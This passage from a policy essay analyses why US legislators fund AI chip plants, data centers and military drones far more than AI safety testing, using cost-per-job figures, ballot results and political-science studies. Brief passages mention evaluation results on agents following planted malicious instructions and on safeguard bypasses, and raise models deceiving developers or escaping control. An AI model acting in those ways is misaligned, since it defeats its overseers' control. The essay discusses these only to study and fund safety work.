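The grants are only part of the cost, because the companies can also claim the federal tax credit. TSMC's award was for a planned investment of $65 billion. If the original 25% credit applied to all of it, the credit would be worth $16.25 billion, and the federal cost per permanent job would rise from $1.1 million to $3.8 million. Some of the investment won't qualify, so $3.8 million is an upper limit at that rate. States have also offered subsidies, including about $2 billion from Ohio for two Intel factories that were supposed to employ 3,000 people.

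Construction figures can count everyone who works on a site at any time, so a welder who spends four months there would count the same as one who stays for three years. The permanent jobs are only promised. In February 2025, Intel postponed its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or later. It also planned to finish 2025 with about 75,000 employees in its main business, down from 99,500 a year earlier.

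CAISI is not a cheaper way to create jobs. The requested expansion would cost $16 million a year and add 34 positions, or about $470,000 per position each year. If a TSMC job lasted 20 years, even the $3.8 million figure would come to only $190,000 a year. A legislator who wanted nothing but jobs would have a reason to choose the factory. (These figures leave out suppliers and other businesses that depend on the factory, and they assume that the company wouldn't have built it without the subsidy.)

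Most supporters of the CHIPS Act also wanted to depend less on factories in Taiwan, so a high cost per job doesn't show that the law was a mistake. But the high cost makes it unlikely that jobs alone were the reason for spending so much, since almost any other program could have created many more jobs for the same money.

The actions of Texas's two senators also suggest that local jobs don't fully explain support for chip subsidies. Both are Republicans, and Samsung and Texas Instruments both had large plants in the state. John Cornyn helped write the subsidies, but Ted Cruz voted against the final law.

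The 2025 reconciliation law is a harder case for the jobs argument, because local jobs weren't enough to save tax credits for technologies that Republican leaders disliked. The law raised the credit for chip factories and phased out credits for wind and solar power, although Republican districts had received most of the new investment in clean-energy factories. Some House Republicans had asked their leaders to keep the wind and solar credits because of that investment.

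### Data centers and state tax exemptions

The jobs argument is much weaker for data centers. Virginia has more of them than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that construction of a typical data center building employs about 1,500 people at its peak. Once the building opens, it employs about 50, roughly half of them contractors.

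More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Data centers replace their servers every few years, so the exemption keeps saving their owners money long after the construction crews leave. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in FY2023, which is 93 times CAISI's annual budget, although much of the equipment would have been for ordinary cloud computing.

*Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) found that at least ten states lose more than $100 million a year to these exemptions. The report is by Good Jobs First, a group that criticizes business subsidies. Texas had expected its exemption to cost $130 million in FY2025, but less than two years later it raised the estimate to $1 billion.

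The cost per job varies widely depending on which jobs one counts. An earlier Good Jobs First report, from 2016, found an average subsidy of almost $2 million per job at the data center itself across 11 large deals. Virginia's auditors estimated that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs a year across the state, including jobs in construction, at suppliers, and at the businesses where these workers spend their wages. Dividing $928 million by 74,000 gives only about $12,500 per job.

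The lower figure assumes that Virginia would have had no data centers without the exemption. In 2019, the auditors had estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption depended on it, which would raise the cost to about $14,000 per job. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of business incentives in general and concluded that they change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. At 25%, the cost would be about $50,000 per job. Data centers probably respond to incentives more than most businesses do, because they can serve customers from many places and spend so much on taxable equipment. But when most states offer the exemption, much of its effect may be to stop companies from moving to a neighboring state.

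Tax revenue gives local governments a better reason than jobs to want a data center. Virginia's auditors found that data centers supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in one county. The sales tax exemption used to attract them mostly reduces the state's revenue. This is close to the law of 1/n, because the county can collect property tax on a data center every year while residents of the whole state share the cost of attracting it.

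### Whether voters reward these deals

Politicians can benefit from a subsidy even if it creates few jobs. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky tested this for their book *Incentives to Pander* (2018). Their survey experiments described a governor's attempt to attract a company, varying whether the governor had offered tax incentives and whether the company came. Respondents thought better of governors who had offered incentives, even when the company went elsewhere, because the offer showed that the governor had tried.

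They also found that cities with elected mayors offered larger incentives, with weaker oversight, than cities run by appointed managers. We would expect this if the incentives are partly meant to win votes. But cities that choose to elect a powerful mayor may differ in other ways, and people may not vote the way they respond to a short description in a survey.

Some deals help politicians less in real elections. In 2017, Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn about $3 billion for a factory that was supposed to employ 13,000 people. Opponents made the cost an issue, and Walker narrowly lost the next year's election. He might have lost anyway, since 2018 was a bad year for Republicans, but the deal evidently didn't win him enough votes to stay in office. The factory never came close to its promised size. In 2021 the state signed a much smaller deal,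 worth up to $80 million for about 1,450 jobs, and Microsoft later bought part of the land for data centers.

### The 2026 votes against data centers

In 2026, voters had an unusual number of chances to vote directly on AI construction. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3 alone, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters chose to limit data centers in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year by November 13. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control.

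These results don't mean that 98% of American towns oppose data centers. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that citizens had put 31 of the 38 measures known in September on the ballot by petition, so towns where people were angry enough to collect signatures were bound to be overrepresented. More than half of the 38 measures were in Ohio, and nine were only advisory.

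The exception by November was Harwood, North Dakota, where Applied Digital was already building a data center. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. The new rules would have applied only to future projects, and the mayor, who opposed them, objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centers.

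The industry won more clearly in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters on December 1 approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city would lease the project to the developer's companies, which would make agreed payments in place of taxes. Opponents had forced the vote by collecting 425 signatures against each of two ordinances. Also in December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on large data centers.

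The local votes are a serious problem for the claim that legislators support AI construction because voters want it nearby. A data center can reverse the law of 1/n. Suppose its benefit of 10√x goes equally to people in all four districts, who use the AI services it runs, while the host district bears the whole cost in noise, water use and higher electricity bills. The host then wants a size of about 1.6, although the efficient size is still 25. Under these conditions, local voters would block projects that would benefit the country as a whole. Property taxes and lease payments can change the calculation, and the result in Clarksville suggests they sometimes do.

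The votes refute the argument for, at most, some kinds of capability spending. Most concerned zoning and moratoriums, and none could change the federal tax credit for chip factories or funding for a supercomputer at a national laboratory. People may welcome a factory with thousands of jobs and oppose a data center with 50. Many state exemptions also date from years when few voters had heard of data centers, so voters' anger in 2026 is weak evidence of why legislators passed them.

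The voters also did not ask for more safety research. An Ohio township's moratorium on data centers does not increase CAISI's budget, and someone who wants a data center built in another county may have no opinion about testing AI models.

State legislators had begun to question the exemptions before these votes, with limited success. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill. Ohio's legislature tried to end its exemption in the 2025 budget, but the governor vetoed that too. Minnesota changed its law in 2025 so that large data centers would pay sales tax on electricity, but the same law extended their equipment exemption from 20 years to 35.

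## Checking the competition and national-security argument

National defense spending is hard to explain by jobs or lobbying alone. Defense protects everyone in the country, as a successful AI safety test does, yet the Defense Department received $1.01 trillion for FY2026. One possible reason is that legislators can easily see what the money is for.

### What makes a purpose legible

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" for the way governments simplify a society so that they can count, tax and manage it. Appropriators similarly need to simplify, because they judge hundreds of programs in a few months, most of them outside their expertise. They can more easily fund a purpose they recognize. A purpose is legible to them if it has a named rival, a responsible agency, a committee that treats it as its own and a measure of progress.

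The table scores four purposes on these features, with 2 for clearly present, 1 for partly present and 0 for absent.

| Purpose | Rival | Agency | Committee | Measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Chip plant | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Test for cyberattack ability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic alignment research | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Drones score well because China is an obvious rival, the Pentagon has a group for autonomous weapons, the Armed Services committees oversee it, and anyone can count drones. The count doesn't show whether they would win a war. A chip plant loses a point because different committees handle its grants and its tax credit.

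To test a model for cyberattack ability, evaluators typically give it hacking tasks on an isolated network and count how many it completes. A lower count the next year wouldn't prove that anyone had prevented an attack. The rival is also less clear, since foreign hackers might misuse a model that an American company built. CAISI is responsible for running such tests, but its budget is a tiny part of what its committees oversee.

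Researchers in basic alignment study, for example, how to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep behaving well afterward. No foreign government causes that problem. NSF, CAISI and DARPA can each fund parts of the work, but none of them leads it, and legislators have no accepted way to measure whether AI systems became better aligned last year.

The scores are rough judgments, and giving the four features equal weight is arbitrary. Legibility can also result from funding, not just attract it. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) describes a Senate committee's proposal to put robot warfare under a four-star general. If Congress agrees, drones will have a powerful advocate in future budgets because legislators already wanted to fund them.

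### The rival-nation argument from Japan to China

Americans have cited foreign rivals to argue for computing funding since at least the 1980s. Four proposals show how much money they requested and what they planned to do about safety.

| Proposal | Main rival | Federal money sought | Provision for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 | Japan | $600 million over five years | No separate budget item |
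| SEMATECH, 1987 | Japan | $100 million a year for five years | None at first |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by FY2026, and $8 billion a year for military AI research by FY2025 | A chapter on testing and reliability, but no share of the headline totals |
| Senate AI roadmap, 2024 | China | At least $32 billion a year for civilian AI | Funding for the AI Safety Institute, with no sum |

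In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe a disagreement inside the agency over how to ask for the money. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing research, wanted to fund general advances in chips and AI. Robert Cooper, the director, thought Congress would want specific military products, so the plan promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

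DARPA wanted reliable machines because soldiers would depend on them. The computer scientists Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman objected in 1984 that AI systems would fail in situations their designers hadn't foreseen, which are common in battle. The agency went on to spend about $1 billion over a decade. Japan's rival project ended in 1992 without the commercial breakthrough its American admirers had feared.

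By the time 14 American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in chip sales, and a Pentagon advisory panel had warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. SEMATECH's members matched the government's funding for it. American chipmakers regained the lead in the early 1990s, but Japan's economic slump, South Korean competition in memory chips and Intel's success with processors all helped, so SEMATECH's contribution is hard to measure.

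In 1992, after a campaign by environmental and labor groups, Congress set aside $10 million, one-tenth of SEMATECH's federal money, for cleaner and safer chipmaking. The safety concern was toxic chemicals, but the case is a useful precedent for attaching safety money to a program that Congress already supports. One-tenth of the Energy Department's AI funding for FY2026 would be about $89 million, almost nine times CAISI's budget.

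By 2021 the rival was China. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 and asked it what the country needed to compete. The commissioners, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treated safety mainly as a matter of "justified confidence", reasoning that soldiers and officials wouldn't use AI they couldn't trust. They recommended more testing and better standards, and said that only humans should be able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

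Four senators, including Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds, repeated the commission's civilian target in their roadmap of May 2024. Schumer compared it with the $50 billion he expected China to invest. The senators also wanted money for NIST's testing facilities and for the center that became CAISI, but gave no figure for either.

Congress never came close to $32 billion. SCSP estimated funding at about $3 billion a year in 2024, less than a tenth of that amount. Yet competition with China had helped the chip industry win $52.7 billion in 2022. Such competition is therefore not enough by itself to produce a large appropriation. It seems to be more effective when an organized industry asks for the money and can promise something as visible as a factory.

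### The $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon's FY2027 budget request provides a recent test of the argument. It included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the group had received $225.9 million in FY2026, so the request was about 242 times as large. All but $1 billion of the requested money depended on Congress passing a new reconciliation law.

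Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that reconciliation money would give the Pentagon more choice about when to spend it, which suited a fast-changing technology. He also described some requests in the package as one-time increases. But relying on reconciliation left 98% of the group's money dependent on a bill that might never pass.

The Armed Services committees of both chambers and the House Appropriations Committee supported the $1 billion in the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is less than 2% of the full request but more than four times what the group had in FY2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed limiting the group's funds, along with the defense secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier laws required.

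Senate appropriators went further in November. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the military services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion, the total would be 7% of the request and almost 18 times the FY2026 amount.

The same bill moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular appropriations. The autonomous-warfare group accounted for about 15% of the reconciliation request, but its $3 billion is about 4% of the money moved. By contrast, the administration had requested $43.4 billion through reconciliation to start multiyear contracts for critical munitions, and the committee provided $40.6 billion for such contracts. The war with Iran had shown that American munitions stocks were too small, so senators could point to a shortage that had already happened.

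They objected at least partly to how the Pentagon had asked for the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threat and lists drones among the priorities. But the committee argues that progress depends on steady annual funding, and complains that the military had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it.

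The remaining money has no clear route through Congress. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reports that Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins doubted in June that another reconciliation bill with defense money would pass. A House plan in July contained $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, which defense hawks thought far too little, according to *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, though *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) notes that this may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion.

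*Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that by November 19, House Republicans were calling the $350 billion package dead unless it came with spending cuts. They had 16 days left in session before Democrats take control in January. Senate leaders still called reconciliation an option. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said in June it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if the package failed. The group could therefore still end up with more than the committees have offered.

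Military AI computing has done worse. The Congressional Research Service lists a $29.5 billion request for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal," all of it through reconciliation, and shows no money for it in any committee's bill. (This is probably part of the $46 billion for AI computing counted earlier.)

These decisions fit the argument quite well, as long as it doesn't claim that Congress will pay for every AI program the Pentagon presents as necessary to beat its rivals. Even after refusing most of the request, senators proposed an addition for autonomous warfare that is 300 times CAISI's annual budget.

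### Recasting safety work as security

Presenting AI safety as a security problem can make it easier to understand. The Biden administration had already started doing this. In November 2024, the center that is now CAISI set up a task force with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models for national-security risks.

The Trump administration changed much more of the language. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of the center's research partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center that June, he said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed center would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it would also help American companies and watch foreign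 competitors.

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how these purposes can mix. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When evaluators used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

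Those are safety tests, and they are useful to anyone choosing a model. But CAISI also compared the models' costs and measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A legislator could support the evaluation as protection for users, help for American companies or criticism of China, and having several reasons to support it probably makes such work easier to fund.

The FY2027 request takes the same approach by appealing to American "dominance," but House appropriators offered less than a third of the requested increase. The security argument may have helped CAISI avoid the cuts that other parts of NIST faced, but it hasn't made the center large.

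It hasn't made the center stable either. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press story published by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

The center also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The halt is a problem for the center's budget as well as for the public, because NIST had offered more published evaluations as the measurable result of its FY2027 increase.

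The AP's account of the center's informal reporting to the White House relies on two former officials who asked not to be named. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president who controls an agency's findings has more reason to pay for them.

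### Export controls in the same bill

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, is a good comparison for CAISI because both belong to the Commerce Department and get their money from the same subcommittees. The bureau received $235 million for FY2026, a 25% increase, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a statement from the advocacy group ARI.

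The Senate's FY2027 bill would give the bureau $414.2 million, another 76% increase. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans say the money will protect advanced technologies "from foreign adversaries." The increase alone would fund CAISI at its current level for almost 18 years. The House bill would give the bureau about $450 million.

Spending on export controls counts as neither capability nor safety spending, because the controls neither build AI systems nor stop them from causing harm. But the bureau's growth suggests that rivalry with China can persuade lawmakers to fund restrictions on a technology as well as its development, which is encouraging for safety advocates who want to use the same argument.

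But the bureau has advantages besides China. The law requires it to process license applications, its agents can report seizures and prosecutions, and chip smuggling gave Congress a visible failure to fix. MacKenzie, whose group had lobbied for the increase, cites reports that blame underfunding for some of the smuggling. The bureau also controls many products that have nothing to do with AI. The comparison shows what a program can win from these subcommittees when its duties and results are easy to see, but not how much of the money is due to competition with China.

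### Whether security money would reach alignment research

The national-security argument supports some kinds of safety work better than others. It helps justify testing whether a terrorist could use a model to make a weapon, or whether a Chinese model contains a hidden backdoor. It is less useful for justifying research into why a model might deceive its own developers, because the threat there comes from the model itself rather than a foreign government or terrorist.

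Alignment research could still gain if the total budget grew enough. Suppose a center spends $4 million of its $10 million budget on alignment. It then adopts a security mission, its budget rises to $27 million, and the alignment share falls from 40% to 20%. Alignment now gets $5.4 million, and it would lose money only if its share fell below about 15%. The shares are invented, because CAISI doesn't publish such a split, but the example shows why a narrower mission can be worth accepting. Accepting one without more money is dangerous, because if the budget stays at $10 million and the share falls to 20%, alignment research loses half its funding.

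CAISI has been much closer to the second situation so far. Its mission changed in 2025, and Congress has given it no increase since.

The two kinds of work do overlap. The ability to break into computer networks makes a model dangerous in a criminal's hands and could also help it escape its developer's control. The AP describes growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents, and an agent that breaks into a real system gives legislators a specific incident to investigate. Members of the House Science Committee also showed some interest beyond misuse when they expanded CAISI's proposed duties to include research on how AI systems reach their outputs.

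However, a center whose stated purpose includes American dominance may get results that conflict with that purpose. If its tests showed that the best American model was less controllable than a Chinese one, publishing the results would protect users but hurt the companies the center is supposed to help, so senior officials would have a reason to delay the report.

### The case that the rivalry is real

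Legislators may be funding military and industrial AI because they are right about the threat. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make most of the world's most advanced chips. Drones have also changed warfare, and Ukraine alone made more than a million of them in 2024. An American army with a few thousand drones would be badly prepared for a similar war, and alignment research would not fix that.

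A lead over China could also make AI safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each competitor has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow development, so the competitor with the highest c − s wins, and then avoids disaster with probability s.

Suppose the United States has a capability of 1.0, and China has 0.8 and takes no precautions. The United States can then choose a safety level of almost 0.2 and still win. If its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6, it can choose a safety level of almost 0.6. Capability spending that extends a careful country's lead would therefore reduce the risk of disaster.

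The benefit disappears if the rival responds. If both countries raise their capability by 0.5, the lead is still 0.2, so the United States has no more room for safety than before. The model also assumes that the leader will use its advantage to be careful, which a government focused on dominance might not do.

Safety research can help in the same race by reducing the capability lost to each unit of safety. If it halves that loss, the winner is whoever has the highest c − s/2. With its original lead of 0.2, the United States could then choose a safety level of almost 0.4 and still win. This would work even if China learned the same methods, as long as it still chose not to use them. If China did use them, it would be a stronger competitor at any given level of precaution, but its systems would also be less likely to cause a disaster.

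Competition with China is therefore a good argument for some capability spending but a poor one for spending so little on safety. The $17 million increase the administration wanted for CAISI is 0.03% of its request for autonomous warfare, so the country could easily afford both. Skilled people are harder to share, because AI companies and the military want to hire many of the same researchers.

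## Looking for a constituency for safety research

If Congress gave CAISI nothing in its next funding law, the center's staff, the developers whose models it tests, and a few dozen advocacy groups would notice at once. Most of the people its tests might protect would never hear about it. CAISI therefore has a weak constituency, meaning that few organized groups would notice a cut and be able to punish legislators for it.

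Voters can sometimes protect a program that has no organized group behind it. The best evidence on whether they would protect safety research comes from natural disasters, because governments also have to choose between preventing disaster damage and paying for it afterward.

### Whether voters reward prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and disaster damage in about 3,000 American counties. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

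In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

Incumbent party's vote share = a × relief + b × preparedness + c × damage + d × previous vote share + county effects + year effects

The county effects control for lasting differences between counties, and the year effects for national conditions such as the economy. Spending covers the three years before each election and is measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

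They found that a was 0.454, which is clearly above zero. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party would gain about three-quarters of a percentage point there:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77

At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness (b = −0.136) was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

Voters ignored preparedness spending even though it worked well. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the benefit at about $15 per dollar when later years are included. They note that this is an average and that the next dollar would probably achieve less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

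They also tested several reasons why voters might behave this way. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main cause. Large projects did no better with voters than small ones. The form of the spending mattered more, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes and relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Safety research is like debris removal in that it pays nothing directly to individual voters.

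The study covers presidents. Healy and Malhotra did a preliminary analysis of Senate elections, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether members of Congress face the same incentives.

### The evidence that voters do want prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure." Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute this, because election results alone can't show what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief afterwards. Prevention was chosen by 69% and relief by 20%. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

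These opinions were fairly stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for giving priority to prevention was 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for it, and 0.72 among people who had also read arguments for relief. Gilens and colleagues found the same pattern in ballot measures, where those on disaster prevention passed about as often as others.

They argue that voters don't reward prevention spending because they rarely hear about it. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, while a new levee may get little coverage. Both studies could therefore be right, since voters may favor prevention when asked but fail to reward it because they don't know who funded it.

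Legislators may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about disaster relief than prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in both, and information about past losses could increase support for preparedness. AI safety advocates have no such information about the losses they fear most, because those losses haven't happened.

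### Why voters might punish a politician for prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains low spending on prevention with a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational. They know that politicians spend too little on prevention but reelect them anyway. They would even punish a politician who spent more, because they can't tell why the politician wants to spend the money.

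An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 20% of politicians are self-serving and always spend heavily on prevention, because the contracts go to their friends. The other 80% are public-spirited and spend heavily only when the danger is serious, which is half the time. If an incumbent spends heavily, the chance that the incumbent is self-serving is

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 1/3

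A randomly chosen challenger has only a 20% chance of being self-serving, so voters do better by replacing the incumbent. Public-spirited incumbents who want to keep their jobs then spend little even when the danger is serious, which makes heavy spending look even more suspicious.

CAISI has faced this kind of suspicion from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who accused its earlier leaders of using national security as a cover for censorship. But the model probably fits levees better than it fits a $10 million testing center that most voters haven't heard of. Gilens and colleagues also found that people didn't consider the risk of corruption a very strong reason to prefer relief over prevention.

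### Credit for a disaster that didn't happen

The political scientist Douglas Arnold identified two conditions a policy must meet before the public will reward or punish politicians for it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) summarizes them as visibility and traceability. An outcome is visible if people notice it and start asking what caused it, and traceable if they can connect it to something the government did.

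When a safety test helps prevent an attack, nobody notices, because the attack never happens. If Congress freezes CAISI's budget in 2026 and an attack that testing could have prevented succeeds in 2029, everyone will see the attack, but few people will trace it to a funding figure in a committee report. Legislators therefore have little incentive to fund the testing.

Some evidence suggests that traceability matters in elections. Hamel, in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, compared two job programs from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly, while the Public Works Administration paid private companies that hired them. Both programs provided work, but only the first won votes.

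Other evidence suggests that politicians worry more than voters do about traceability, or how easily voters can connect a policy with its effects. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which legislators responded to traceability but prospective voters were indifferent. These results don't necessarily conflict with Hamel's, because Hamel studied people judging a program they had lived with, while the experiments asked people to compare policies in advance.

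An agency can make its work more visible. Pierson notes that NASA drew much more attention to each flight by choosing a crewed space shuttle over unmanned alternatives, which supporters hoped would strengthen the program. The choice also made the Challenger disaster far more damaging to the agency. CAISI's closest equivalent to a launch is a published evaluation of a well-known model, but the center stopped publishing its research in 2026.

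### How patients' groups moved research money

Medical research also protects people who can't tell whether it has helped them, yet some of it has very effective advocates. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012), the study compared federal research spending on each disease with the number of deaths it caused, the size of its advocacy groups and their appearances at congressional hearings. Diseases with strong advocates received millions of dollars more over the period.

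The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) reports that each $1,000 advocates spent on lobbying was associated, on average, with $25,000 more in research money for their disease the next year. This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the increase. A promising new treatment, for example, could attract both lobbyists and research money.

If the same ratio applied to AI, advocates could raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $27 million by spending $680,000 on lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI each spend more than that on federal lobbying in three months. But the ratio would probably be lower for CAISI, because the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was growing quickly in the years Best studied, while appropriators have been cutting NIST's laboratories.

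Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, studied how lobbying works, using data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Lobbying led to more "soft earmarks," passages in appropriations reports that urge NIH to study a particular disease. NIH seemed to respond by inviting research proposals on those diseases. Lobbying worked best when scientists had recently made progress on a disease or deaths from it had risen.

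According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, lobbying and soft earmarks accounted for 3% to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Rare diseases made up less than a third of NIH's grants, so the overall effect was modest, at no more than about 5% of all grants. The groups were mostly redirecting money within an agency that already spent nearly $30 billion a year. AI safety advocates have no budget of that size to redirect, but they would work through the same kind of document, since CAISI's funding level also appears in report language.

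### What patients have that people exposed to AI risk lack

People diagnosed with a disease learn that they belong to a group. They meet each other in clinics and support groups, and some of them can tell a congressional committee what the disease has done to them. Nobody is diagnosed with exposure to AI risk, and because almost everyone may be exposed, no particular group has a reason to meet.

Patients can also cite death tolls when they argue for funding. After activists made AIDS the best-funded disease, advocates for other diseases complained that they were getting fewer "dollars per death," and policymakers pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to mortality rates. By that measure, research to prevent an AI catastrophe would deserve no funding, because no one has yet died in one.

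Some diseases also lack a strong constituency. Best observed that stigma weakens advocacy for lung cancer and liver disease, and that people with pancreatic cancer often die too soon after diagnosis to campaign. Victims of the worst AI disasters might have no time to organize at all.

A few people harmed by AI do resemble patient advocates. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee. They were identifiable, sympathetic and able to name the product they blamed. But they mainly wanted companies to make chatbots safer for children, which Congress can require without funding alignment research.

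### Who asked for CAISI's money in 2026

The most direct evidence of an organized constituency is a letter that ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations sent on April 21 to the four senior House appropriators responsible for NIST's budget. The signers included:

- **Companies and trade groups:** Workday, Imbue, Leela AI, Trustible, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Alliance for Digital Innovation
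- **Universities:** Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and an ethics center at Duquesne
- **Safety groups:** the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and others
- **Broader policy groups:** Third Way, Public Knowledge, the Institute for Progress and New America's Open Technology Institute

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta didn't sign, although all five had signed the 2024 letter asking Congress to authorize the center. No labor union, hospital association or police organization signed either, and groups like these can bring members from a legislator's district.

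The signers wanted Congress to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the FY2026 level, but they didn't say by how much, so any increase, however small, could satisfy the request. Their letter doesn't mention the $27 million that the administration had requested for CAISI less than three weeks earlier. The chip companies, by comparison, had asked Congress for $50 billion.

The letter relies mainly on competition. It says more money would help maintain "the United States' edge" in AI and support the administration's priorities, and it mentions "safeguarding the public from harm" as a further benefit. This was a sensible way to approach a Republican committee, but it makes the letter weak evidence of how many organizations would lobby for safety research under that name.

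House appropriators later proposed an increase for CAISI, to up to $15 million. The signers' letter may have helped, but the president had already asked for a larger increase.

Many of the nonprofit signers don't depend on a large membership. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, helped start NSF's safety program and has funded the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Institute for Progress and researchers at UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. A few rich donors can solve the problem Olson described, in which everyone waits for someone else to pay, but they can't supply thousands of voters who will call their representative about a committee report. Opponents can also dismiss the groups as a project of a few billionaires.

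### Polls on support and on priorities

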